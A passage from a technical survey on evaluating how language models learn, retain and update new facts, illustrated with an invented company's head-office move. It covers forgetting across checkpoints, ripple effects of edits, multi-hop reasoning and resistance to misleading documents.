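| 8 | 7.76 | 38% | 17 |
| 10 | 7.65 | 35% | 13 |

A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity would have picked the one with the worst recall. Longer training lowered the recall of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Over 100 epochs on the 100 main pages, its recall peaked at about 38% within five epochs, then settled at 20 to 23%, below the 30% it had scored before training. The untrained model scored about 60% with the right page in its prompt, so the questions themselves were not the main obstacle.

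A steady average can also hide changes. In the ten-epoch run, the small Llama model's recall was 40% at epochs 4, 6, 8 and 10, yet at each of those points five or six people or places had just dropped below the 60% threshold. Some of this movement may be noise, since there were only ten questions about each person or place and one changed answer could move it across the threshold. Untrained models could also already answer many of the questions, so these figures mix the learning of new facts with the loss of old ones.

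Continued pretraining on web pages has given better results. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on pages collected after each model's cutoff. Five improved on questions about news from after the cutoff, and five improved on questions about older news. Most of the pages came from web addresses already in earlier collections, so the training probably repeated old material along with the new. Mousavi and colleagues instead trained their models on a much smaller set of pages, repeated ten times.

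But the averages again hid losses. On true-or-false questions about older news, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 26.0% and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across 191 comparisons, settings with more new correct answers also had more new errors, about 0.6 more for each additional correct answer. Some of these changes must be guesses that came out differently, since true-or-false questions have only two options.

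The final checkpoint can also make knowledge look more stable than it was. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) placed single copies of documents at known points in the training of OLMo 2 models. At the end of training, early and late documents had left equally strong traces in the model's likelihoods. But a series of 69 checkpoints showed that each trace rose sharply after the model trained on the document and then decayed. The earliest documents kept at most about 21% of their peak, and the latest about 82%, so the final traces matched only because the early ones had peaked higher. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) similarly warns that two models can reach the same final accuracy through different mixtures of early learning, late learning and forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at a single checkpoint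 cannot show whether knowledge was erased or is only hidden.

### Small models and invented facts

The request-form experiments used models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the twenty-fact study used 4 billion for its main results, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for a current frontier model. The distinction between storing a fact and recalling it is more likely to hold, because Calderon and colleagues also found it in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But they tested facts from Wikipedia that the models had learned in their original training. It is still unknown whether a frontier model would lose a newly trained fact after twenty further updates.

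Jang and colleagues' invented countries also had no earlier capitals for the models to give instead. A model trained on the move of Korvane's capital from Brennick to Tallis can still produce "Brennick", so when the form of a request fails to elicit "Tallis", the model may confidently give the old answer.

### A test schedule

An evaluator can tell the three failures apart only by running the same tests at several points.

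| When | Test | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | All the tests below, with and without Korvane's notice in the prompt | These scores are the floor and the ceiling for each test |
| After each epoch | Complete a training sentence, accept Tallis, and reject Brennick and other cities | If no score rises above the floor, the model has not learned the fact |
| At the end of training | Request forms with different endings, and reversed questions | If the model completes the training sentence but fails here, it has learned the fact but not how to answer these forms |
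| At the end of training | Application and implication questions, graded strictly and leniently | If only the lenient score is high, the model can state the fact but not use it, and needs more varied examples |
| After 1, 5, 10 and 20 later updates | The same tests, and the log-probability of the statement with each city | If the model passed before and fails now, later training has made the fact unusable |
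| After such a failure | Put the notice back in the prompt | If the model still fails, the later training has probably damaged more than this fact |
| After such a failure | Retrain a copy on half of the earlier facts and test the other half | If the other half recovers, the facts were hidden and not erased |

The recovery test needs a group of facts, because retraining on Korvane's move itself would teach the answer again. It should also include some facts that the model never received, since retraining may improve guessing. If the evaluator chooses a checkpoint by its scores after each epoch, the final score should come from different questions, because a checkpoint that did well by luck would otherwise look better than it is.

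The later updates should resemble the ones the developer plans to make. If the developer intends to train on single sentences, a test that follows Korvane's move with twenty carefully varied facts would give overly optimistic results.

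## Checking whether a new fact carries its consequences with it

A system may answer "Tallis" to every wording of the question about Korvane's head office and still quote the office's rent in marks, the currency used in Brennick. To find such errors, an evaluator works out what else must be true if Korvane has moved and what must stay the same, then asks the system about each.

### Five checks on one fact

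Suppose the model also knows that Ilse Maren founded Korvane and that the company's registered name is Korvane Instruments. The move then allows the following checks, including two forms of composition.

| Check | Question | Correct | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Which company has its head office in Tallis? | Korvane | No other company has its head office there |
| Alias | In which city is the head office of Korvane Instruments? | Tallis | The model knows the registered name |
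| Composition, new fact as the link | In which country is Korvane's head office? | Ostria | The model knows that Tallis is in Ostria |
| Composition, new fact as the answer | In which city is the head office of the company Ilse Maren founded? | Tallis | The model knows what she founded |
| Exclusion of the old value | Is Korvane's head office in Brennick? | No | A company has one head office at a time |
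| Preserved fact | Who founded Korvane? | Ilse Maren | The model knew this before the update |

A wrong answer counts against the update only if the assumption behind the check holds. Exclusion checks, for example, work for head offices but not for citizenship, because a person can gain a second citizenship without losing the first. Like other yes-or-no checks, they also need the opposite question, "Is Korvane's head office in Tallis?"

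Some consequences are too uncertain to test. Korvane's chief executive may have moved to Ostria, but the notice doesn't establish it. Other facts have more than one possible consequence. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who become siblings. Siblings normally share a father, but which person's father changes depends on who adopted whom. Evaluators should leave such questions out or add the missing detail to the new fact.

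The two composition questions look alike, but one is much harder. When the new fact is the link, the answer is "Ostria", which need not appear anywhere in the notice. When the new fact is the answer, the system only has to say "Tallis", which training on the notice has already made more likely. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, trained replacement facts into three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 81 to 89% of questions correctly when the new fact was the answer, but only about 30% when it was the link. In one model's main test set, 241 of 300 cases were of the easier kind, so a single average would have hidden most of the failures.

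### The violation rate

A system can miss the country question because it never accepted the move, because it doesn't know where Tallis is, or because it knows both facts and fails to combine them. Plain accuracy counts all three as the same error. The violation rate counts only the third:

violation rate = (cases where the system accepts the premises but not the conclusion) / (cases where it accepts the premises).

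The evaluator tests the premises with separate questions. Suppose 100 companies have moved abroad, and a system gives these results.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Does not accept the move | 20 |
| Accepts the move, but doesn't know the new city's country | 20 |
| Accepts both premises and names the right country | 45 |
| Accepts both premises and names another country | 15 |

If the system also names the wrong country for the first 40 companies, its accuracy is 45% and its violation rate is 15/60, or 25%. Of its 55 errors, 40 come from missing premises, so training it to reason better would fix at most 15.

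The violation rate can also be low when an update has failed. A system that accepts only five of the moves and draws the right conclusion from all five has a violation rate of zero and an accuracy of 5%. If it accepts none of them, the rate is undefined. An evaluator should report the violation rate together with the accuracy and the number of cases where the system accepted the premises.

In a retrieval system, a violation may occur because the search missed the new fact. The question "Which city is Korvane's head office in?" is likely to retrieve the notice, but "Which currency does Korvane pay its head office rent in?" may not. The case should still count as a violation because the system as a whole contradicts itself, but the saved documents will show that the generator was not given the premise.

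In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) used this measure on an early question-answering model. They wrote 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and used a pair of rules to express that two categories exclude each other, such as "a bird is not a fish" and "a fish is not a bird". The model answered yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and a separate store kept its answers. A program called a constraint solver then changed some of the stored answers, weighing the model's confidence in each answer against the rules that answer broke.

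Consistency, which is one minus the violation rate, rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. F1, an accuracy score that penalises both missed truths and false positives, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. For example, the model had called a pine both a plant and a vertebrate, and the solver rejected "vertebrate" because rejecting "plant" would have broken many more rules. But the solver also changed the correct answer that a rat is not a cat, because rats have tails and catch mice. That change made the stored answers more consistent with the rules but less accurate.

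### The reversal curse and RippleEdits

Two studies from 2023 established that trained facts often fail such checks. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 rewordings of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. When the training sentences put the name first, the model, given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The same kind of model could easily reverse a fact that was in its prompt.

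In the same study, GPT-4 could name a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but could name the famous child when given the parent only 33% of the time. The gap is now much smaller for facts from original training, as GPT-5's results on reversed questions show. This smaller gap is weak evidence about Korvane, because original training data may state a fact in both orders, while a developer might train on the notice in only one.

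Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a set of edits with questions about their consequences. Four of its six criteria cover aliases, two forms of composition, and facts about the same subject that the edit should not change. A fifth, logical generalization, covers consequences that follow from a rule, such as new siblings when a person's mother changes. The sixth tests whether the model retains old values that are still correct, such as a person's existing siblings when a new one is added.

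The study compared methods that edit a model's weights with a simpler alternative, which began the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. The prompt did better, beating the editing method ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, averaged over three groups of facts. On edits to well-known subjects, LLaMA also answered more questions about unchanged facts correctly with the prompt (78.0%) than after ROME (20.6%).

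This comparison favored prompting because the prompt always contained the new fact, whereas a retriever can fail to find it. Cohen and colleagues also scored each method only on the edits it had made successfully, so the methods may have been tested on different questions. And a model that goes along with "Imagine that" may only be reasoning hypothetically, whereas an evaluator wants to measure what it believes.

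In a sample of LLaMA's failures after ROME, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and was wrong in some other way in 34.5%. With the fact in the prompt, it avoided answering in 71% of failures. An evaluator who looked only for the old answer would miss most of these failures.

RippleEdits can also mark a model wrong for reasons unrelated to the edit, because it takes its linking facts from Wikidata. If someone moves to a new university and the model places that university in a different city than Wikidata does, the model may reason correctly and still be marked wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore made versions of the questions that allow for what the model knows. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after weight editing.

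| Questions | Consequences of a rule | Two-step composition |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 33.2% |
| Only those whose linking facts the model knows | 19.5% | 34.6% |
| Linking fact supplied in the prompt | 33.1% | 68.4% |

Removing the questions with unknown linking facts barely changed the scores, so missing knowledge was not the main problem. The model stated the edited fact correctly 99% of the time, which implies a violation rate of roughly 80% for the rule-based questions. Putting the linking fact in the prompt doubled the composition score, even with the edited fact still in the weights.

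Dong and colleagues address this by working out the consequences in advance and editing those too. They collected rules from Wikidata, kept those that a language model rated as generally true, and used them to derive related facts. This raised the score for rule-based consequences from 19.3% to 61.5%. A developer who wants the model to get Korvane's country right can do the same. But the evaluator then has to keep some other consequences out of the training text to test whether the model can derive them.

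### Positive and negative ripple rates

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, reduce these checks to two numbers for each edit. They list the related facts that should change and those that should not, and calculate

positive ripple rate = (facts that should change and now get the new answer) / (facts that should change)

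negative ripple rate = (preserved facts answered correctly before the edit but not after it) / (preserved facts).

A perfect edit would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. They applied five weight-editing methods to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. They used edits from RippleEdits but their own lists of related facts.

| Method | Positive ripple rate | Negative ripple rate |
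|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

On average, the edits changed about 63% of the facts that should have changed and broke about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. GLAME did best on both measures, so updating more of a fact's consequences does not always mean breaking more of the other facts.

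The negative ripple rate can understate how much knowledge a model loses, because its denominator includes facts the model never knew. Suppose an evaluator tests five preserved facts about Korvane. The model knew four of them before training and gets two of those four wrong afterwards. The negative ripple rate is 2/5, or 40%, but the model has lost half of the facts it knew. Dividing by the number of facts it knew beforehand would fix this.

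The results also depend on which preserved facts are tested. AlphaEdit has the worst negative rate in the table, yet in Shi's tests on newer models it preserved 93 to 99% of the facts tested. Shi asked about the same relation for other subjects, such as a different person's citizenship, and about unrelated facts. Huang and colleagues' preserved facts include other details about the edited subject, such as an athlete's nationality after a change of team. AlphaEdit attaches its change to the subject's name, so damage to other facts about that subject could plausibly explain the difference, although the models differed too. The Korvane question set therefore needs preserved facts about the company itself as well as about Dorrin Mills.

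### ImplicitHop

Ripple rates measure what happens after one kind of update. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) instead compared stored facts with facts in a prompt, using chains of real facts from Wikidata. A two-step question might be "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" The study sampled 200 chains of each length from one to six steps, built from 30 relations that have a single answer, such as director, father and birth year. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

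They took several precautions to make sure that a correct answer required combining the facts:

- **No shortcuts.** They dropped a chain if Wikidata linked two of its non-neighbouring entities directly, or if a later entity appeared in an earlier one's name.
- **Known facts only.** When a model had to rely on its weights, they first asked about each fact in the chain separately. If the model missed one, they left the chain out of its score.
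- **Invented names.** When the facts were in the prompt, every entity had an invented name, so the model could not answer from memory.
- **Decoys.** They mixed in sixteen other chains with the same relations. Without these, a model asked for a birth year could pick the only year in the prompt. With them, choosing one of the 17 final answers at random would be right about 6% of the time.

The main results cover three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. When the facts were in the prompt, all three models correctly answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step questions. When the facts were in their weights, they correctly answered only 37 to 64% of two-step questions, although each model had correctly answered a separate question about every fact involved. They correctly answered at most 12% of questions with four or more steps.

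The advantage of having the facts in the prompt also shrank as the chains grew longer. Kimi's accuracy with facts in the prompt was 99% at three steps, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek had fallen to chance by five steps and Nemotron by six. At six steps, accuracy was 2 to 6% from the weights alone and 4 to 29% from the prompt with invented names. It was 36 to 71% when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let the models draw on both sources.

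A second test shows that models can fail to combine even two facts when both are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked about points one, two or three steps from a starting point. The three models named a direct neighbour 99 to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40%. They listed all the direct neighbours 71 to 100% of the time, but all the points two steps away at most 12%. Twelve other models showed the same pattern.

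This task is harder than following a chain, probably because each point has about three neighbours and the model has to rule out points it can reach in one step. A question about Korvane's country resembles a chain, while "Which of our suppliers share a country with Korvane's head office?" is closer to the network because the system has to search several branches.

### Limits of the comparison

The stored facts in ImplicitHop came from original training, so the 37 to 64% figure does not predict how a model will handle the move after training on it. Models usually do worse with newly trained facts. In Shi's experiments, the original models correctly answered 51 to 54% of two-step questions about their old facts. After ordinary fine-tuning replaced the first fact in each chain, they correctly answered about 30%. With CaKE, a method that adds training examples for practising multi-step reasoning,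 they correctly answered 27 to 34%.

Shi traced the problem to the model's hidden states. To find the country of "the city where Korvane has its head office", the model has to represent that phrase as Tallis early enough for its later layers to look up Ostria. After fine-tuning, one model could give the new answer when asked directly, but its hidden state at such a phrase was still about as far from the new entity as before. In 25 to 56% of their errors, the fine-tuned models answered with the intermediate entity, which in this example would be Tallis instead of the country.

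An intervention supports this explanation. Shi replaced the state at the linking phrase with the one the original model produced when it read the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. On one model, this raised accuracy on fill-in questions from 21–28% to about 55%, while inserting an old or unrelated entity gave at most 20%. The model therefore still had the second fact and could use it.

Shi then built the same correction into training. The method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the loss,

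‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "Korvane's head office city" and e is the original model's state after reading "Tallis" in "This is about Tallis". Training lowers this term by moving h towards e. A second term keeps the states for other companies where they were. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to between 62 and 71%, higher than the models had scored on their own old facts. Low scores after ordinary fine-tuning are thus not a fixed limit of storing facts in weights.

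Ordinary training does even worse when both facts are new. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented marriages and birthplaces. The models learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance at naming the birthplace of Russ's spouse. They succeeded when the two facts appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. An evaluator who adds both Korvane's move and a change to Tallis's country should therefore record whether any training document mentions both.

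ImplicitHop also favours the prompt, because the prompt contained every fact in the chain. If Korvane's notice gives only the head office's new location, Tallis, the model has to combine that retrieved fact with the country it has stored for Tallis. The main ImplicitHop results do not test this case. The closest evidence, from RippleEdits, is old and inconsistent. On composition questions about recent facts, LLaMA answered 74.8% correctly with the new fact in the prompt and the next one in its weights, against 47.8% after ROME. GPT-NeoX did better after ROME, with 54.3% against 29.0% for the prompt.

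The invented names also make the task easier because the models had no old value, like Brennick, to override. A fairer comparison would use the same new facts for both routes, as a controlled study of reversals and syllogisms did.

Unreliable recall could explain some of the two-step failures, since a model can recall a fact in the wording used by the known-fact filter and miss it in another. If it recalled each fact 80% of the time inside a longer question, it would get 0.8², or 64%, of two-step questions right, which equals the best result from the weights. At four steps the same calculation gives 41%, but the models reached at most 12%, so recall at that rate can't explain the low accuracy on longer chains.

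Smaller models may fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. Each prompt contained three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about one of those other people. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, so a small generator may not match the perfect two-step scores in ImplicitHop.

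### How far written reasoning closes the gap

Most of these tests forbid the simplest remedy, which is to let the model write before it answers. It could then write "Korvane's head office is in Tallis" and look up Tallis as though the user had named it. This would put the stored fact in the context window, where ImplicitHop's models combined facts much more reliably.

Balesni and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest evidence that this works. The models that had scored at chance on questions about the invented marriages and birthplaces reached good accuracy when they reasoned step by step. Their training had included worked examples of such reasoning about other people, so a model trained only on Korvane's notice might benefit less.

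Reasoning also helps with recall, and Calderon and colleagues found the largest gains on rare facts and reversed questions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations for gains on questions that need only one fact. Extra tokens give the model more computation regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. Selecting reasoning that contained no false statements improved accuracy further. In Korvane's case, a model that first writes "Korvane is based in Brennick" is likely to go on to Velland and the mark, with each step consistent with the first.

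Newer models also need written reasoning less. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on multi-step questions about known facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. More capable models than these now exist.

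Detkov and colleagues kept reasoning off throughout, so none of these studies measures how much reasoning would narrow ImplicitHop's gap. A simple follow-up experiment would run the same chains with reasoning on, both with the facts in the prompt and with the facts trained into the weights. It would then need to compare any remaining gap with how often the written steps recalled a wrong fact.

When testing an updated fact, the evaluator should grade the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. As with the edit about Japan's official language, a model may write "Tallis" and then reject it as fictional, and that problem needs a different fix than failing to find the fact. The evaluator should also include a set of questions with reasoning turned off if the deployed system will sometimes answer immediately, such as when it fills in the country field of a form.

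## Testing beliefs against contrary documents and long conversations

After a system has taken in Korvane's move, it will still receive other text about the company, such as old brochures, forum posts, later notices and users' remarks. Its answer should change in response to reliable corrections but not irrelevant or unreliable passages, so a test needs to measure whether the answer changes when it should, not just how often it changes.

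### When the answer should change

A passage can be relevant or irrelevant to the question, come from a reliable or unreliable source, and agree with what the system already believes or not. Combining these gives eight kinds of passage. In the table, the system already believes that the head office is in Tallis, and Pelmar is a third city.

| Relevant | Reliable | City named | Passage | Correct answer |
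|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tallis | Korvane's latest annual report gives its head office as Tallis | Tallis |
| Yes | Yes | Pelmar | A later notice from Korvane announces a move to Pelmar | Pelmar |
| Yes | No | Tallis | An anonymous post puts the head office in Tallis | Tallis |
| Yes | No | Pelmar | An anonymous post puts the head office in Pelmar | Tallis |
| No | Yes | Tallis | The Tallis council publishes a bus timetable | Tallis |
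| No | Yes | Brennick | Korvane reports on its factory in Brennick | Tallis |
| No | No | Tallis | An anonymous post praises the cafés in Tallis | Tallis |
| No | No | Brennick | An anonymous post complains about Dorrin Mills in Brennick | Tallis |

Only the second passage warrants a change, so a system that ignored every passage would get seven of the eight right. Two separate rates prevent this from looking like success:

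warranted change rate = (reliable corrections that the system adopts) / (reliable corrections)

unwarranted change rate = (other passages after which the system drops a correct answer) / (other passages)

Both rates should include only facts that the system gets right without the passage. The second should also be reported separately for each type of passage. A system that believed every relevant statement would fail only on the anonymous post about Pelmar. It would fail there every time, but its overall failure rate would be only one in seven.

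*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar test that pairs one question with a verified update, a plausible false update and insufficient evidence. It recommends varying a source's authority separately from how persuasively the passage is written. For Korvane, this means writing the anonymous post in prose as polished as the company's notice.

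No fixed rule, such as "always follow the document", gives the right behaviour everywhere. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, score a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal as 0. If documents are right with probability π, always following them has an expected score of

π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, a system that always follows the documents would average 0.8 with a store where 90% of them are right, but −0.4 where only 30% are. A system that always relied on its weights, and was right 60% of the time, would average 0.2 with either store, so which system scores higher depends on the share of documents that are right. Pham and Tran tested thirteen methods on questions where they changed only the supplied context, and none did well on both right and wrong contexts. An evaluator should therefore report what share of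 the test documents are right, and keep it close to the share in the store that the system will use.

### How models treat conflicting sources

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models 3,629 questions about news events. Each question came with a true passage, a passage containing a planted false answer, or a passage without the answer. They also asked every question with no passage to find out what the model already knew. The basic prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge.

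For events before their training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers, OpenAI's o4-mini 33.9%, and three other models about 80%. For events after the cutoff, the rates were 72% to 94%. These higher rates are less alarming than they look, because the false passages were fluent and written like news, and a model that knew nothing about the event had little reason to doubt them. An evaluator who expects a system to reject a false notice about Korvane has to include some sign that the notice is unreliable.

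Lai and Huang then told the models to check the passage's reliability and either answer from it or abstain. On the earlier events, this raised the rate at which o4-mini adopted false answers from 33.9% to 87.0%. The rate for GPT-5.1 rose to 74.8%, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. The instruction combined a reliability check with a rule giving the passage priority. Another prompt, which warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers the models had lost.

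This matters for comparing the two ways of adding a fact. An instruction to prefer its own knowledge would help a model that learned of the move in training to keep answering "Tallis", but it would push a retrieval system back to "Brennick", the answer in its weights.

Models also make little use of a source's reputation. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them the figure a named news site gave. A model should move further towards a reliable site than an unreliable one, move further when the site's figure is closer to the truth than its own, and keep an answer that was already right. The models mostly met only the third standard. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%. But when two sites differed in reliability, models moved further towards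 the more reliable one only 51 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger and newer models were no better at this.

Some of the failure came from the models misjudging the sites. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site first, the ratings correlated only moderately (0.41) with published ratings. The size of a model's change also correlated only moderately (0.46) with its own ratings, so the models did not fully use even their own judgement.

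In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) described two sources that disagreed, gave each a track record, and then swapped the records to measure how much the model's choice changed. Newer models vary more on this measure.

| Model | Identifies the source with the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
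| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

GPT-5.4 largely ignored track records but responded strongly (70.2 points) to whether reports rested on independent evidence. These conflicts had no single right answer, so a small change is not necessarily an error. When a trusted record settled a conflict, all five models answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time. For Korvane, the evaluator should ask in a separate conversation which source is more reliable. A system that answers this correctly but still adopts the anonymous post has a different problem from one that can't tell the sources apart.

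### The Neighbor-Consistency Belief score

A system that answers a question correctly every time may still change its answer easily when contradicted. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, then showed the model a discussion in which other AI agents unanimously gave the same wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

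They propose that a belief is more robust if the model also knows the facts around it. Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), is

S = p(target) × [p(neighbour 1) × … × p(neighbour m)]^(1/m),

where each p is the share of samples in which the model answers that question correctly. The second factor is a geometric mean, so having more neighbours does not automatically lower the score. Suppose a system always answers the Korvane question correctly and gets four neighbouring questions right 100%, 100%, 80% and 50% of the time. The product is 0.4, its fourth root is about 0.80, and the score is 0.80. A single neighbour that the system never gets right would reduce the score to zero.

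The dataset has 2,000 facts that don't change over time, 500 each from science, arts and culture, social science and sport. Each fact has about eight neighbouring questions. Some check an attribute of the correct answer, some check a consequence, and some ask the model to pick the answer out from similar ones. A language model wrote the questions, and at least two of three human experts had to approve each one.

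Xu, Zhao and colleagues then applied two kinds of misleading context. One simulates social pressure with statements from other agents, and the other attributes statements to sources ranging from a conspiracy forum to a biography in *Nature*. In both, the context either asserts something false or gives true facts about a similar but wrong answer, such as facts about Leibniz before a question whose answer is Newton.

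One model correctly named Queen Emma as co-founder of the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii, but denied that Emma is remembered for founding a hospital there. After another agent mentioned that Queen Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom, the model named Victoria as the co-founder.

The main comparison covers only facts that a model had answered correctly in every sample. The table shows the relative fall in accuracy after one piece of misleading context, for the 35% of facts with the lowest scores and the 35% with the highest.

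| Model | Other agents, low NCB | Other agents, high NCB | Sources, low NCB | Sources, high NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% | 22.1% | 12.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 11.8% |

High-scoring facts lost roughly half to two-thirds as much accuracy as low-scoring facts did. The gap remained under stronger pressure. When six agents all gave the wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy was 62% on low-scoring facts and 81% on high-scoring ones. Both figures are far above the 33.8% from the first experiment on the same model, so the size of the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the questions and the set-up. Accuracy improved in both groups when one agent dissented with the right answer.

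Asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually reduced the loss of accuracy, but step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased it. The accuracy figures exclude refusals, and the reasoning model refused more often on low-scoring facts.

### Belief or familiarity

A high score may only reflect how often a fact appeared in the model's training data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues had a language model rate how well known each fact was, from 1 to 10. The median rating was about 7 for high-scoring facts and about 4 for low-scoring ones, which were also harder. To separate belief from familiarity, an evaluator would have to compare facts that are equally well known. Familiarity also may not always protect a belief. In the experiments in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), contrary evidence more readily overrode rules that a model had seen frequently.

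Newly added facts make the comparison easier because the evaluator controls how often the model sees each one. But the neighbouring questions need to change. "Is Tallis in Ostria?" is about the correct answer itself, so a model could get it right without any information about the move. Only questions whose answers depend on the move, such as which country Korvane's head office is in, can show whether the surrounding beliefs have changed with it.

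The stress tests are also limited because the context never contains a valid correction, so a system that ignored everything in its prompt would get a perfect result. Some contexts even include a claim that "verified records" support the false answer. Under the standard used in the grid, a model that accepts such records is not clearly wrong.

The same problem affects a training method the study introduces. Xu, Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 32B on paraphrases of 100 facts that it had got wrong. It then answered 92.4% correctly, but only 20.1% under pressure from other agents and 41.6% with misleading sources. Their alternative, structure-aware training, gives a frozen copy of this model the question alone and gives a second copy the question after a related or unrelated passage. Training moves the second copy's answer probabilities towards those of the first. This raised accuracy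 to 58.1% under pressure from other agents and 63.0% with misleading sources.

Part of the gain may come from extra training, since the method started from the paraphrase-trained model and used 30,000 more examples. A model that learns to give the same answer whatever text precedes the question might also reject Korvane's next genuine notice. An evaluator should test such a model on valid corrections before calling it more robust.

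### Change over long conversations and reading

A model's answers can also shift without a contrary document. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured this by asking a model for its view, having it hold a conversation or read, and then asking again. They recorded both the view it stated and its behaviour, which they inferred from the action or software tool it chose. A model that says it supports veganism, for example, might not book a vegan restaurant.

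In the conversation tests, two models debated 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline safety requests, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In the reading tests, models answered 51 political survey questions before and after they either read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors or researched those works online. The table shows the share of answers or actions that changed.

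| Activity | GPT-5, stated view | GPT-5, behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4, stated view | Claude Sonnet 4, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with facts and data | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Online research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

After reading, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated views, the most of any model tested. In debate, Claude's behaviour changed more often than its stated views, so asking a system what it believes can miss a change in what it does. In persuasion, stated views mostly changed within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Newer models have since surpassed all those tested.

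To find out what caused the changes after reading, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each survey question. With selected conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 83 to 90% of its answers, about as many as with the full text. The texts' general slant therefore seems to matter more than any particular argument. However, the method for finding related sentences measured only similarity of meaning, so it may have missed some relevant arguments.

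These figures measure change, which isn't necessarily error, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answer and a good argument might justify a new view. Geng acknowledges in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) that it is unclear which beliefs should change over time and which should stay fixed. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to which every option is correct, so if a model's choice changes as the text grows, the reason can't be that it was unable to solve the problem. They found that size alone did not make models more consistent.

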